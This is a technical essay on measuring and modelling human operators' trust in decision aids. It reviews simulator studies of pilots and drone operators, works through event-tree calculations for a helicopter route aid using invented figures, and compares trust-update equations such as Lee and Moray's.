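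In one test, 28 people used simulated drones to find and supply the survivors of a tornado in Houston. The system suggested flight paths, alternating between good and poor ones every three minutes. Trust ratings were higher with good suggestions, as expected, but only slightly. In the first three minutes, they averaged 2.98 with good suggestions and 2.66 with poor ones.

Participants too often ignored the reminders until a researcher told them to respond. Hartzler and colleagues treat each rating as valid until the participant changes it, but a rating could stay unchanged because trust was steady or because the operator was busy. In a real helicopter, the second explanation would often be more likely.

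Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, ran their experiment in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen pilots with military backgrounds and 14 novices each flew four missions of up to 15 minutes, directing four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. Each mission contained five objects that could be real targets or decoys. A tablet in the cockpit showed the system's confidence that each one was real, and participants had to treat anything above 80% as a recommendation to attack. Before deciding, they could check the readings from individual aircraft. After each decision, a message showed whether it was correct.

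The system was accurate throughout one mission and misleading throughout another. In the other two, it changed after the third object, from accurate to misleading or the reverse. Participants could enter their trust on the tablet at any time, and a prompt blinked after 45 seconds.

Average trust was 3.82 in the two missions that began with good advice and 2.37 in the two that began with bad advice. These averages give more weight to ratings entered soon after feedback. The difference is much larger than in the drone study, perhaps because participants learned the truth after every decision.

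Trust in the mission where good advice turned bad did not differ significantly from trust in the mission where it stayed good. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust. Alternatively, trust may have fallen after the advice turned bad without this showing in the averages. Three of the five recommendations in that mission were good, and the mission average mixes ratings from before and after the change. Plotting the ratings in order would be a better test and would make more use of a continuous measure.

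The score agreed fairly well with a longer questionnaire that participants completed after each mission. The correlation was 0.59 after the researchers merged questionnaire items that overlapped heavily. But the score had no significant relationship with how accurately participants classified the objects or how often they followed recommendations, even though the researchers claim a link with performance in the paper's discussion. The questionnaire correlated with both, at 0.41 and 0.48.

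Even those correlations are weak evidence that trust influenced decisions, because they pool missions where the advice was good with missions where it was bad. Good advice could raise trust and accuracy separately, which would produce a correlation between them. CAE USA, which employs both researchers, funded the study, and its staff helped develop the score.

### What operators do

Without interrupting anyone, software can log every recommendation that a crew accepts, checks or rejects, but deciding which of these acts reveals trust is harder.

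Hartzler and colleagues argue that accepting a recommendation unread indicates high trust, checking it indicates moderately low trust, and rejecting it unread indicates very low trust. Once a person has checked, the decision depends on what they found. Participants in the drone study who checked the suggestions accepted good ones more often than poor ones (0.71 versus 0.26 on average). The difference reflects how well they could judge a flight path on a map, so researchers who recorded only the final decision would confuse participants' judgement with their trust.

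Little data remains once this distinction is made. Participants checked 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions, rejected 96 sets unread and accepted 23 unread. They accepted sets unread more often when trust ratings were high, but the association between ratings and behaviour was modest. Hartzler and colleagues think the workload was too low, which seems right, because people with time to spare can check everything however much they trust the system.

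Operators may reject a recommendation unread for reasons other than distrust. Chaparro Osman, Rebensky and colleagues (2023), in *Wires Crossed in A Digital World*, developed a tool that recommends articles to intelligence analysts and logs whether they save, reject or ignore each one. In an early trial with a mock-up, the two participants tended to reject irrelevant articles without opening them, presumably because they could judge relevance from the title and source. A helicopter crew might similarly reject a route at a glance because it crosses a ridge in cloud.

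Eye tracking can detect checks that a log doesn't record. If the crew looks from the recommended route to a paper chart, they are probably comparing the two. But a long look at the display might only mean that it is confusing. Scielzo and Lin mention a preliminary model that classified operators' trust from their gaze patterns. Its developers trained it on ratings from the drone study, so any errors in those ratings could carry over into the model.

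Heart rate is less promising. In the F-16 study, the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wrist sensors, and usable data came only from the pilots. Their heart rates differed significantly around the feedback messages, but the average difference was 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.28. Learning that they had attacked a decoy might also affect pilots' heart rates for reasons other than trust. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, left physiological measures out of their analysis because they consider such measures closer to measures of stress.

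### When answers and actions disagree

Ranes and colleagues, at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, examined whether trust questionnaires predict what aviators do. Seventeen Army aviators, who had flown an average of about 2,200 hours, each completed four trials of about five minutes in a simulator. They simultaneously tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications. They could hand any of these tasks to automation, either on their own initiative or in response to a prompt when their performance slipped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. It performed tasks instead of recommending actions, so the results apply only indirectly to decision aids.

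Before the trials, the aviators completed a six-item questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they completed the Jian checklist. Questionnaire scores predicted checklist scores, but neither predicted how long the aviators kept the automation on. The automation's reliability also had no detectable effect on its use.

The type of task mattered much more. Across the 68 trials, the aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high. Each additional 10% of the time with the automation on was associated with about one more point on the task score.

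Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour, and conclude that questionnaires alone cannot predict aviators' use of automation. The result is also disappointing for the developers of the Jian checklist, who had hoped ratings and use would fall together as a system got worse. But this was a rather weak test of the checklist, because the sample was small and the researchers lowered the automation's reliability by adjusting its response times and performance limits, changes the aviators may hardly have noticed in five minutes.

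The aviators also gave only one set of answers per trial about automation that did four different jobs. A general score can't explain why someone hands over tracking but keeps communications in the same trial. Asking about each task separately would have been a fairer test of whether trust predicts use. Similarly, a study of the route aid could ask separately about current and outdated maps.

### Calibration by condition

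A general measure of reliance can be just as misleading. Suppose a crew receives 100 recommendations from the route aid, 88 of them right, and accepts 92 of the 100.

| Recommendation (invented figures) | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 84 | 4 | 88 |
| Wrong | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The crew accepted 8 of the 12 wrong routes (67%) and refused 4 of the 88 right ones (about 5%), even though its overall acceptance rate of 92% was close to the aid's reliability of 88%. If the crew had accepted 92 recommendations at random, about 11 of the wrong ones would have been among them, so it can tell good advice from bad a little better than chance.

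Dividing the same decisions by the age of the map shows where the trouble is.

| Map data (invented figures) | Recommendations | Right | Accepted | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80 | 76 (95%) | 74 (92.5%) | 2 of 4 |
| Outdated | 20 | 12 (60%) | 18 (90%) | 6 of 8 |

The crew accepts routes from outdated maps almost as readily as routes from current ones. Its acceptance rate is 2.5 percentage points below the aid's reliability on current maps but 30 points above it on outdated maps. Because most recommendations use current maps, the overall difference is only 4 points. An analyst therefore has to measure calibration separately for each condition that affects the aid's reliability.

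Acceptance rates don't need to equal reliability, even within a condition. The best of the three policies compared earlier was to accept every route from a current map and none from an outdated one, which would give acceptance rates of 100% and 0%. To check whether the crew's expectations are accurate, the analyst should ask the crew how many routes in 100 they expect to be right with each kind of map, and compare the answers with the actual numbers, 95 and 60.

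A trust rating from 0 to 100 is no substitute for asking operators how many recommendations in 100 they expect to be correct. Participants in a study by Yang and colleagues gave the least reliable aid an average final trust rating of 57, but they did not necessarily expect 57 in 100 of its recommendations to be correct.

Measuring by condition also requires more data. With only 12 wrong recommendations, the 95% confidence interval for the crew's 67% acceptance rate runs from about 39% to 86%. The analyst could get more wrong recommendations by using more outdated maps in a simulator, but the crew would then see a less reliable aid than the real one and might trust it less.

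## Drawing and calculating an event tree for one use of the aid

The acceptance figures show that the invented crew treats outdated maps almost like current ones. An event tree can show how many unsafe flights result and whether the crew would ever find out, which those figures don't. The tree starts from a single event, here the aid recommending a route, and splits wherever events could go more than one way. Each branch has a probability, which depends on the branches before it. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence, and the probabilities of all the paths add up to one.

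Engineers use event trees to work out, for example, what could follow a burst pipe in a nuclear reactor. A fault tree works backwards from a particular failure, such as a helicopter flying past a hostile position, to the combinations of causes that could have produced it. This is convenient after an accident, but it leaves out every sequence that ends well. Crews form much of their opinion of an aid on flights where nothing goes wrong, so a model of trust has to include those sequences too.

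A decision tree runs forwards like an event tree, but it includes points where the decision-maker chooses. The analyst works out which choice has the best expected result. In an event tree, the crew's response is another uncertain event, with a probability that reflects what crews actually do. An analyst can also fix the response by a rule, such as "always accept", and calculate what follows.

### Five branch points

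The tree for the route aid first branches on whether the map data are current, because this changes the probabilities at later branches. The data are current with probability 0.8. The tree then branches on whether the recommendation is right, which has probability 0.95 if the data are current and 0.60 if they are outdated. Next, the crew accepts, checks or rejects the route. The last two branches are the outcome (whether the crew flies a safe route) and then whether the crew learns whether the aid was right.

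| Branch point | What its probability depends on | Where an analyst could get the number |
|---|---|---|
| Are the data current? | The aid's supply of maps | Dates in the map database |
| Is the recommendation right? | The aid | Tests over terrain with known hazards |
| Does the crew accept, check or reject? | The crew's trust, along with workload, rules and self-confidence | Simulator logs |
| Is the route flown safe? | The earlier branches, and the crew's skill at checking and planning | Simulator exercises with known hazards |
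| Does the crew learn if the aid was right? | Feedback during and after the flight | Debriefings, compared with what the instructor knows |

Trust directly affects only the third branch point. With better calibrated trust, the aid would still make 12 wrong recommendations in 100, but the crew could follow fewer of them.

The crew's response can depend only on what the crew can see. If the display doesn't show the age of the map, the analyst has to give the crew the same probability of checking on both data branches, however much the two differ in risk. For the same reason, a crew can't reject wrong routes more often than right ones unless it has some sign that a route is wrong. Analysts can easily break this rule when filling in a tree, because they know which branch is which.

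The order of the branches also depends on the working procedure. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) models a person using an AI assistant on a series of problems such as medical diagnoses. The person first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and may revise the decision. Afterwards, the person learns whether the decision was accurate and what the AI had predicted, and rates their trust from 0 to 10. A tree for this procedure would need an early branch for whether the first decision was right, but none for feedback, since everyone gets it. The helicopter crew, by contrast, sees the aid's route before planning its own, and no one tells it the right answer after landing.

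### Three policies compared

Suppose that a check catches 80% of wrong routes and never makes the crew reject a right one. Suppose also that the crew replaces every wrong route it catches with a safe one, and that half of the wrong routes it flies are found to be wrong. These figures are all invented. The table covers a crew that checks only when the data are outdated, with one row for each path through the tree.

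| Data | Recommendation | Crew's response | What the crew sees | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Right | Accepts | Safe flight | 0.760 |
| Current | Wrong | Accepts | Danger | 0.020 |
| Current | Wrong | Accepts | Apparently safe flight | 0.020 |
| Outdated | Right | Checks, then accepts | Safe flight | 0.120 |
| Outdated | Wrong | Checks and catches the error | An error on the map | 0.064 |
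| Outdated | Wrong | Checks, misses the error and accepts | Danger | 0.008 |
| Outdated | Wrong | Checks, misses the error and accepts | Apparently safe flight | 0.008 |

The probability of catching an error, for example, is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.064. The crew flies a wrong route on four of the seven paths, whose probabilities add up to 0.056, or 5.6 wrong routes in 100. The same calculation for two other policies gives this comparison.

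| Policy (invented figures) | Checks per 100 | Wrong routes flown, current data | Wrong routes flown, outdated data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Check only when data are outdated | 20 | 4 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Always check | 100 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Because two-thirds of the aid's errors (0.08 of 0.12) fall in the outdated-data branch, the 20 checks on outdated data prevent 6.4 wrong routes, while the 80 on current data prevent only 3.2. On average, a check on outdated data prevents eight times as many wrong routes as a check on current data.

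This gain depends on the crew knowing the age of the map. A crew that checked 20 routes in every 100 at random would still fly about 10 wrong ones. With the same number of checks, showing the map's date on the display therefore prevents more than four wrong routes in every 100.

Checks also take time from other work. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, describes a trial in which a planning tool could lead one controller to plan for an aircraft to climb in front of another. The plans were safe, but the controllers who had to carry them out did not trust them and watched the aircraft closely in case they came too near each other. This may have added to their workload. The trial did not show the expected increase in traffic capacity, and mistrust of the tools was one of the reasons cited.

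The tree shows when a check is worthwhile. On current data, a check prevents a wrong route with probability 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so it is worthwhile only if the burden of checking is less than 4% of the harm that a wrong route does. On outdated data, the threshold is 32%. A crew should check every route if the burden is below 4% of that harm, and only routes based on outdated data if it is between 4% and 32%.

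These thresholds also help in judging whether an operator is complacent. Kelly and colleagues cite Neville Moray, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Raja Parasuraman, who call operators complacent if they monitor less often than the best strategy requires and sceptical if they monitor more often. By this standard, a missed fault is weak evidence of complacency, because even the best strategy misses some faults. If the invented crew correctly limits its checks to outdated data, it still flies 5.6 wrong routes, but 4 of them come from current data, which it had good reason not to check. Moray and his colleagues add that people want operators in air traffic control or a power station to monitor more often than the best strategy requires, but they don't specify how much more often.

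Some of the assumptions make checking look more effective than it is. Earlier, the crew found a safe route only 75% of the time when planning alone. If this also applies after the crew catches an error, it flies 7.2 unsafe routes in 100 instead of 5.6 when it checks only outdated data, and 4.8 instead of 2.4 when it checks everything.

A check might also make the crew reject a right route and replace it with a worse one of its own. When the data is current, the aid's routes are usually right, so checking does more harm than good if it leads the crew to reject more than about 13% of right routes. When the data is outdated, checking helps no matter how many right routes the crew rejects, because the crew then plans better than the aid.

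### When considering advice makes decisions worse

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, use a similar calculation to question whether people should consider an aid's advice at all. The text dates from the late 1980s. In its main example, an aid is right 70% of the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. The person thinks about each recommendation and accepts half of them. After rejecting one, the person has less time left for the problem and is right only 40% of the time. The combined accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, compared with 0.6 for the person alone and 0.7 for accepting every recommendation.

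This result depends on the person being unable to tell good advice from bad. Lehner and colleagues defend this as the natural starting assumption, arguing that otherwise the less accurate problem solver would outperform the more accurate one before doing any independent work on the problem.

The defence is reasonable when wrong advice looks exactly like right advice, but it doesn't hold for the route aid. A crew that accepts only routes planned from current map data accepts 86% of the right recommendations (76 of 88) and 33% of the wrong ones (4 of 12). It can do this without studying the routes or planning better than the aid, because it only needs to know when the aid's map is out of date.

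Lehner and colleagues agree that the result changes when people can tell correct advice from wrong advice. If the person accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.66. They say that this more than makes up for the drawbacks of evaluating and rejecting advice. That is true compared with working alone, which gives 0.60, but not compared with accepting all the advice, which gives 0.70. On their figures, a person who accepts a share *d* of the correct advice and rejects the same share of the wrong advice has an accuracy of 0.28 + 0.54*d*. Choosing which advice to accept is therefore more accurate than accepting all of it only when *d* exceeds about 0.78.

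In another of their examples, the aid is right only 55% of the time, but the person accepts 90% of its correct advice and 10% of its wrong advice. The combined accuracy is then 68%, higher than the person or the aid could achieve alone, so a mediocre aid can be useful to someone who can usually tell when it is wrong.

People can also benefit from knowing their own limits. Suppose the person decides at the start whether to solve the problem alone or take the aid's answer, and correctly predicts their own success or failure 70% of the time. Accuracy is then 0.74, compared with 0.66 for a person who judges the aid's advice with the same skill. The two kinds of knowledge are equally valuable here, and the whole difference comes from the time people spend considering advice they then reject. The self-knowledge example assumes that no time is lost. If the person judging the advice also lost no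 time and kept an accuracy of 60% after rejecting it, the result would again be 0.74.

In the paper's last calculation, Lehner and colleagues consider an aid that makes the same mistakes as its user. They suppose that it solves every problem the person could solve, and some others. Accuracy is then 0.67, which they call a small decline from 0.68. The earlier figure was actually 0.66, and it included a loss of time that the new calculation leaves out. If both calculations leave out the loss of time, accuracy falls from 0.74 to 0.67, so shared mistakes reduce accuracy more than Lehner and colleagues suggest.

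The assumption that checks catch 80% of errors may not hold for the route aid, because the crew may check the aid's route against a paper chart from the same old survey. If these checks catch none of the errors on outdated data, a crew that checks only outdated data flies 12 wrong routes in 100, the same as a crew that never checks. A crew that checks everything flies 8.8. An analyst should therefore ask how well checks work on each branch of the tree, and in particular what information the crew checks against.

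Lehner and colleagues suggest teaching users how the aid works, or building in rules that flag when users should probably ignore it. Kelly and colleagues report some support for both ideas. In experiments by Mary Dzindolet's group, students performed better when they knew when an aid was likely to err. In a study of naval command systems, explanations of how a system reached its decisions and handled uncertainty helped operators predict when it would be correct.

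A system could also decide when to give advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes one that offers advice only when it is likely to help the user. In a large experiment, people made significantly better decisions with this system than with fixed, non-interactive advice. Noti and Chen also report benefits for human learning and more positive responses to the advice. The system now has to make the discrimination that Lehner and colleagues wanted from the user, so its success depends on how well it can predict when the person needs help. A route aid that couldn't detect that its map was outdated, for example, would give advice at the wrong times.

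Marvin Cohen, who co-wrote the paper on ignoring advice, returned to the subject in the late 1990s. With Raja Parasuraman and others, he developed a training strategy and the model mentioned earlier, in which trust is perceived reliability. The tree for the route aid is an illustration and does not reproduce their model, but trust in the tree would be the crew's own estimates for the second branch point, one for each kind of data. A crew that estimates 88% for both has no reason to check old maps more often than new ones, even if it can see their dates.

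### What the crew can learn from its flights

The crew bases its estimates partly on earlier flights, and the final branch point determines how much it can learn from them. In an earlier example, only one wrong route in four became apparent. Even if half do, a crew that always accepts the aid's route sees 6 failures in 100 flights and infers that the aid is 94% reliable, when the true figure is 88%.

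Separating the two kinds of data shows that the crew overestimates the aid's reliability most where the aid is least reliable. On current data, the crew sees 2 failures in 80 flights and infers a reliability of 97.5%, when the true figure is 95%. On outdated data, it sees 4 failures in 20 flights and infers 80%, when the true figure is 60%. When a fixed share of errors stays hidden, the overestimate grows in proportion to the error rate.

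A single flight can be just as misleading. Before a flight planned from outdated data, the route has a 40% chance of being wrong. If the flight is uneventful, that chance falls only to 25%, because 4 of the 16 uneventful flights followed wrong routes.

A crew that overestimates the aid can still make the right decision if it overestimates itself too. If half of the crew's own planning failures also stay hidden, it will think its routes are safe 87.5% of the time, when the true figure is 75%. It will still correctly prefer its own planning to the aid's on outdated data, where the aid seems to be right 80% of the time. But if the crew learned its true success rate from marked classroom exercises and knows the aid only from flights, it will compare an accurate 75% for itself with an inflated 80% for the aid, and wrongly prefer the aid.

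Checking improves feedback as well as safety, because the crew learns about every error it catches.

| Policy (invented figures) | Wrong recommendations the crew learns about, per 100 | Reliability it infers |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 6 | 94% |
| Check only when data are outdated | 9.2 | 90.8% |
| Always check | 10.8 | 89.2% |
| Always reject unread | 0 | No basis for an estimate |

A crew that checks only the routes from outdated data infers a reliability of 64% for them, close to the true 60%, but still overestimates the aid's reliability on current data. A crew that rejects every recommendation unread may learn nothing about the aid. Likewise, a crew that rejects only the routes from outdated data might not notice if a software update made those routes much better.

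The share of errors that stay hidden is uncertain and probably depends on their size. Kelly and colleagues cite a study by Moffa and Stokes in which only large discrepancies made medical staff doubt a diagnostic system. They thought uncorrected small errors could gradually lower the quality of diagnosis. Operators might similarly overlook a route that passes a little too close to a mast.

In some work, nobody can supply the missing answer. *Missing Pieces* (2024) studied gig drivers using an AI decision aid and notes that neither the drivers nor the aid could observe the true distribution of available jobs in real time. Drivers could know what they had earned in an evening but not what they would have earned from other jobs. The paper's prediction, based on an existing model of trust, is that among users who start with equal trust, those who perceive the outcomes as meeting or exceeding the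 aid's estimates will rely on it more. If so, users could come to rely more on an aid because its estimates were modest, even if its advice were no better.

### Guesses, partial influence and memory

An analyst who draws the tree has to include paths that accident reports and acceptance logs omit, particularly a wrong route that the crew flies without incident. The probabilities on those paths are the hardest to obtain because nobody notices the error, which is also why the crew can't learn from it. An analyst can estimate the aid's error rate by testing 100 recommendations against known terrain, but usually has to guess what share of errors crews never notice on operations.

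Varying the guesses shows which ones matter. If the share of outdated data doubles to 40%, a crew that always accepts flies 19 wrong routes in 100 instead of 12. A crew that checks only outdated data flies 6.2 instead of 5.6, so predicting its errors requires a less precise estimate of that share. If checks catch only half of the errors, checking outdated data leaves 8 wrong routes and checking everything leaves 6. The policies rank the same in each case, partly because the calculation assumes that checks never lead the crew to reject a right route. Universal checking could become the worse policy only without that assumption, as it did when checks led the crew to reject too many right routes.

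The three responses also simplify real behaviour. A crew may follow half of a recommended route, or reject the route but still approach from the north as it suggested. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found effects of this kind in treatment decisions. In one condition, an AI advised against certain plans. In the three cases where it wrongly warned against a high-quality plan, the share of decisions matching the plans it mentioned fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The size of the shift did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

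In those poor-advice cases, plans that the researchers classed as adjacent to the ones mentioned were more likely to be optimal than other plans (odds ratio 2.9, confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The estimate is rough, and this type of advice had little effect overall. A tree that recorded only whether participants obeyed the AI would miss the difference between adjacent plans and others. Extra branches for partial acceptance would help, but each needs its own probabilities.

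Signal detection theory can model trust without discrete categories. It treats a judgement as a comparison between the strength of the evidence and a cutoff at which the person's answer changes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains how to measure trust in an aid that sorts cases into two classes, such as dangerous and safe. If people's cutoff depends on the aid's answer, they are taking that answer into account, and a larger difference between the cutoffs indicates greater trust. Comparing the actual difference with the theoretically best one shows whether people give the aid too much or too little weight.

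A similar calculation works for the age of the route aid's map. If flying a wrong route and discarding a right one do equal harm, the cutoff depends only on the odds that the route is right. On current data those odds are 95 to 5, so the crew should reject a route only if the chart evidence is at least 19 times as likely for a wrong route as for a right one. On outdated data, the cutoff is 1.5. If flying a wrong route does ten times as much harm as discarding a right one, the cutoffs fall to 1.9 and 0.15. The crew should then reject a route from outdated data unless the chart gives fairly strong evidence that it is right. A crew that uses the same cutoff for both kinds of data ignores the map's age, even if it checks every chart.

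This approach captures small changes in how much weight the crew gives the aid. But to estimate the cutoffs, a researcher needs many judgements on cases with known answers, which are easier to collect in a laboratory than in a helicopter squadron. The event tree is also still useful for following what happens after the judgement.

A single tree doesn't account for earlier uses of the aid, so it gives the crew the same chance of accepting a route on the flight after a near miss as on the flight before it. Attaching another tree to the end of every path for each further use soon becomes impractical. With two options at four of the branch points and three at the fifth, there are up to 48 paths for one use and up to 2,304 for two.

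An error may also affect trust in functions that the tree does not describe. Kelly and colleagues report that when a pump's display performed poorly in Muir and Moray's simulated plant, participants lost trust in the same pump's control system, which was working well. Their distrust did not spread to similar but independent systems. A helicopter crew that notices a bad route from the aid might begin to doubt its fuel estimates too, but trust the radio as much as before. An update rule can use what the crew learned in one tree to adjust the acceptance probabilities in the next, but the analyst still has to decide which of the aid's functions the rule should cover.

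## Modelling how trust changes from one use to the next

An update rule calculates the crew's trust after a flight from their trust before it and what they saw during it. A second formula converts this new trust into the chances that the crew will accept, check or reject the next recommendation. The analyst puts those chances into the event tree for the next flight and leaves the branches for the maps and the aid unchanged, because the crew's trust doesn't affect either.

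The rule can use only what the crew sees. The seven paths in the earlier tree give the crew only three experiences: an apparently safe flight, danger, or an error found on the map. The rule must change trust by the same amount after a safe flight on a correct route as after a lucky flight on a wrong one, because the crew can't tell them apart.

The analyst only has to carry forward the crew's current trust, and perhaps one or two other numbers, from one flight to the next. A computer can simulate thousands of crews by picking a random path through the tree for each flight, updating trust and adjusting the next tree.

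The second formula, which Lee and Moray published in 1994, predicts the share of a simulated plant that operators will run automatically. That share depends on its previous value, on trust minus self-confidence, on the operator's general bias towards automation, and on chance. Raeth and Reising (1998) reprint the formula in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*.

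A simpler model is enough for the route aid. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 1, and the probability that the crew accepts a route unchecked equals the crew's trust. Otherwise, the crew checks the route. The earlier invented figures were that 12% of recommendations are wrong and that checks catch 80% of the wrong ones. With those figures, if a near miss reduces trust from 0.87 to 0.72, the chance of flying a wrong route on the next flight falls from about 11% to about 9%. It falls because the crew checks more often, although the aid is no more accurate.

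### Lee and Moray's equation

Participants in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run automatically or by hand. They rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023, *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*). A pump failed on a single trial one day and on every trial another day (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024, *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*). The experiment could therefore show both how quickly trust recovered from a brief fault and where it settled during a lasting one.

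Lee and Moray first fitted ordinary regressions, which predicted trust from the performance and fault in the current trial. These regressions can't describe a gradual recovery in trust because they leave out earlier trials. Lee and Moray then fitted a time-series equation, which adds the previous trial's trust, performance and fault. The coefficients below come from a report by Raeth and Reising that both Lee and Moray reviewed.

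| Term | Coefficient | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after the previous trial | 0.570 | Carries 57% of earlier trust forward |
| Performance in this trial | +0.062 | Ten more points of performance add 0.62 |
| Performance in the previous trial | −0.013 (0.062 × 0.210) | Removes about a fifth of that gain a trial later |
| Fault in this trial | −0.740 | Each step in the fault code costs 0.74 |
| Fault in the previous trial | +0.296 (0.740 × 0.400) | Returns 40% of that loss a trial later |

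The new trust rating is the sum of the quantities, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus a random term that covers everything else that affects trust and averages zero. Performance runs from 0 to 100 and describes the operator and the automation together. The fault code is 0 for no fault and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35% from the value the operator had set.

If performance stays at 80 and there are no faults, trust settles at about 9.1 under the equation. If a pump then develops a fault of code 3 while performance stays at 80, the new trust is 0.570 × 9.11 + 0.062 × 80 − 0.013 × 80 − 0.740 × 3, or about 6.9.

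| Trial (performance 80, fault code 3) | Fault lasts one trial | Fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| First trial with the fault | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| One trial later | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Two trials later | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Eventually | 9.1 | 6.0 |

Trust recovers quickly from a brief fault because of the coefficient for the previous trial's fault. Without it, trust would reach only 7.9 on the next trial. When the fault continues, the same coefficient offsets part of each new loss, so trust levels off at 6.0.

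In practice, a fault would probably reduce performance too. If performance fell from 80 to 60 in the same trial, trust would drop by another 1.24 points, to about 5.7. According to the equation, an operator who prevented this loss by controlling the pump manually would trust the automation more than one who did not. This is a little odd, since the operator deserves the credit, but the performance measure doesn't separate the operator's contribution from the automation's.

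With performance at 100 and no fault, the equation predicts trust of 11.4 on a ten-point scale. Predicted trust exceeds 10 when performance stays above about 88. An analyst could cap the result, but the equation only describes conditions close to those in the experiment.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues make the related objection that the equation does not explain why trust should be a weighted sum, and that it needs measures of performance and fault like those in the plant. It is not obvious how to code a wrong helicopter route as a fault, because it isn't a percentage departure from a value the crew set. An analyst could keep the form of the equation for the route aid but would have to re-estimate all the coefficients.

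The wording of the experiment may also have affected the result. Lee and Moray told participants that they would assess the plant's performance by its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that this may have encouraged people to tie their trust ratings to performance and ignore outside causes.

### A version for combat pilots

Raeth and Reising wanted an equation that a cockpit computer could use to predict how much work a pilot would hand over. They kept Lee and Moray's coefficients but replaced the values from the previous trial with a weighted average of several past values. The weights decline steadily as events get older for an experienced pilot, so older events still count, but much faster for an inexperienced pilot, so the latest events dominate.

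They also made the fault code continuous by adding a code of 5 for total failure and filling in the values between codes. Oddly, this means that total failure lowers trust by only 0.74 points more than a 35% error does, the same as the difference between errors of 15% and 20%. Lee advised them to set code 5 at 45%, which he thought was a more likely extension of his data, but they wanted the scale to include total failure.

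In the model, danger limits how far trust can recover. The model averages past danger, faults and lost performance with equal weights, and a worse average lowers the maximum level of trust. Riley's findings on risk inspired this feature, but Raeth and Reising call the effect on recovery a conjecture and found no justification in the literature for any particular weights.

To test the model, they simulated a three-hour ground-attack mission in which the decision aid fails twice, for five minutes each time, around the target. A second simulation has seven failures. No pilots took part in either, so the results below are predictions from the equations.

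| Simulated result | Experienced pilot | Inexperienced pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest trust in the first of two failures | 46% | 45% |
| Lowest trust in the second of two failures | 45% | 42% |
| Trust regained soon after two failures | 87% | 84% |
| Lowest trust by the last of seven failures | 19% | 14% |
| Work given to automation in the first of two failures | 29% | 41% |
| Work given to automation in the second of two failures | 14% | 34% |

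After the seven failures, the inexperienced pilot loses more trust but returns to 90% about 17 minutes sooner than the experienced one. This follows from the weights, which keep old failures in the experienced pilot's average for longer. The gap in how much work the two pilots give to automation also comes largely from the model's assumptions. Raeth and Reising made the experienced pilot's decisions depend mainly on trust and self-confidence, and the inexperienced pilot's mainly on a general attitude to automation, which they set at 50%.

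The simulations therefore show only what would follow if experienced and inexperienced pilots differed in these ways. The resulting differences in trust are mostly small, and Raeth and Reising say that repeated random simulations are needed to find out whether they are statistically detectable.

The longer memory also conflicts with Lee and Moray's original data, because their equation fitted no better when they added information from two or more trials back. Raeth and Reising argue that danger and differences between pilots might make a longer memory necessary in combat, which is possible, but Lee and Moray's data provide no evidence for it.

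Step length is a less visible problem. Lee and Moray's trials lasted six minutes, whereas the simulated mission moves in steps of 12 seconds. If 57% of trust carries over at each step, only 6% of an earlier change remains after five steps, which take half an hour in the plant and one minute in the cockpit. A 12-second step would need a coefficient of about 0.98 to keep 57% after six minutes. The moving averages slow the decay in the pilot model, but their length isn't based on how quickly real pilots change their minds. Raeth and Reising report Lee's remark about the trial length and agree that matching it would make the results more accurate.

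### Trust as a running count

In Lee and Moray's equation, a fault of code 3 immediately lowers trust by 2.22 points, whether it follows five good trials or 500. That seems wrong for an operator who has used an aid for years. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) offer an alternative in which a long record with the aid makes trust harder to change.

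One model represents trust by a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, determine its shape. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution, *a*/(*a* + *b*). After each success the model adds a fixed amount to *a*, and after each failure it adds a different fixed amount to *b*. Four numbers are specific to each person: the starting values of *a* and *b*, and the amounts added for a success and a failure.

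Suppose that the helicopter crew starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, so its trust is 0.80. A success adds 1 to *a* and a failure adds 3 to *b*. These values are invented. Five successes raise trust to 13/15, or 0.87, and a failure then reduces it to 13/18, or 0.72. The crew needs 20 more successes to get back to 0.87.

| Visible successes before the failure (invented figures) | Trust before | Trust after | Successes needed to recover |
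|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 20 |
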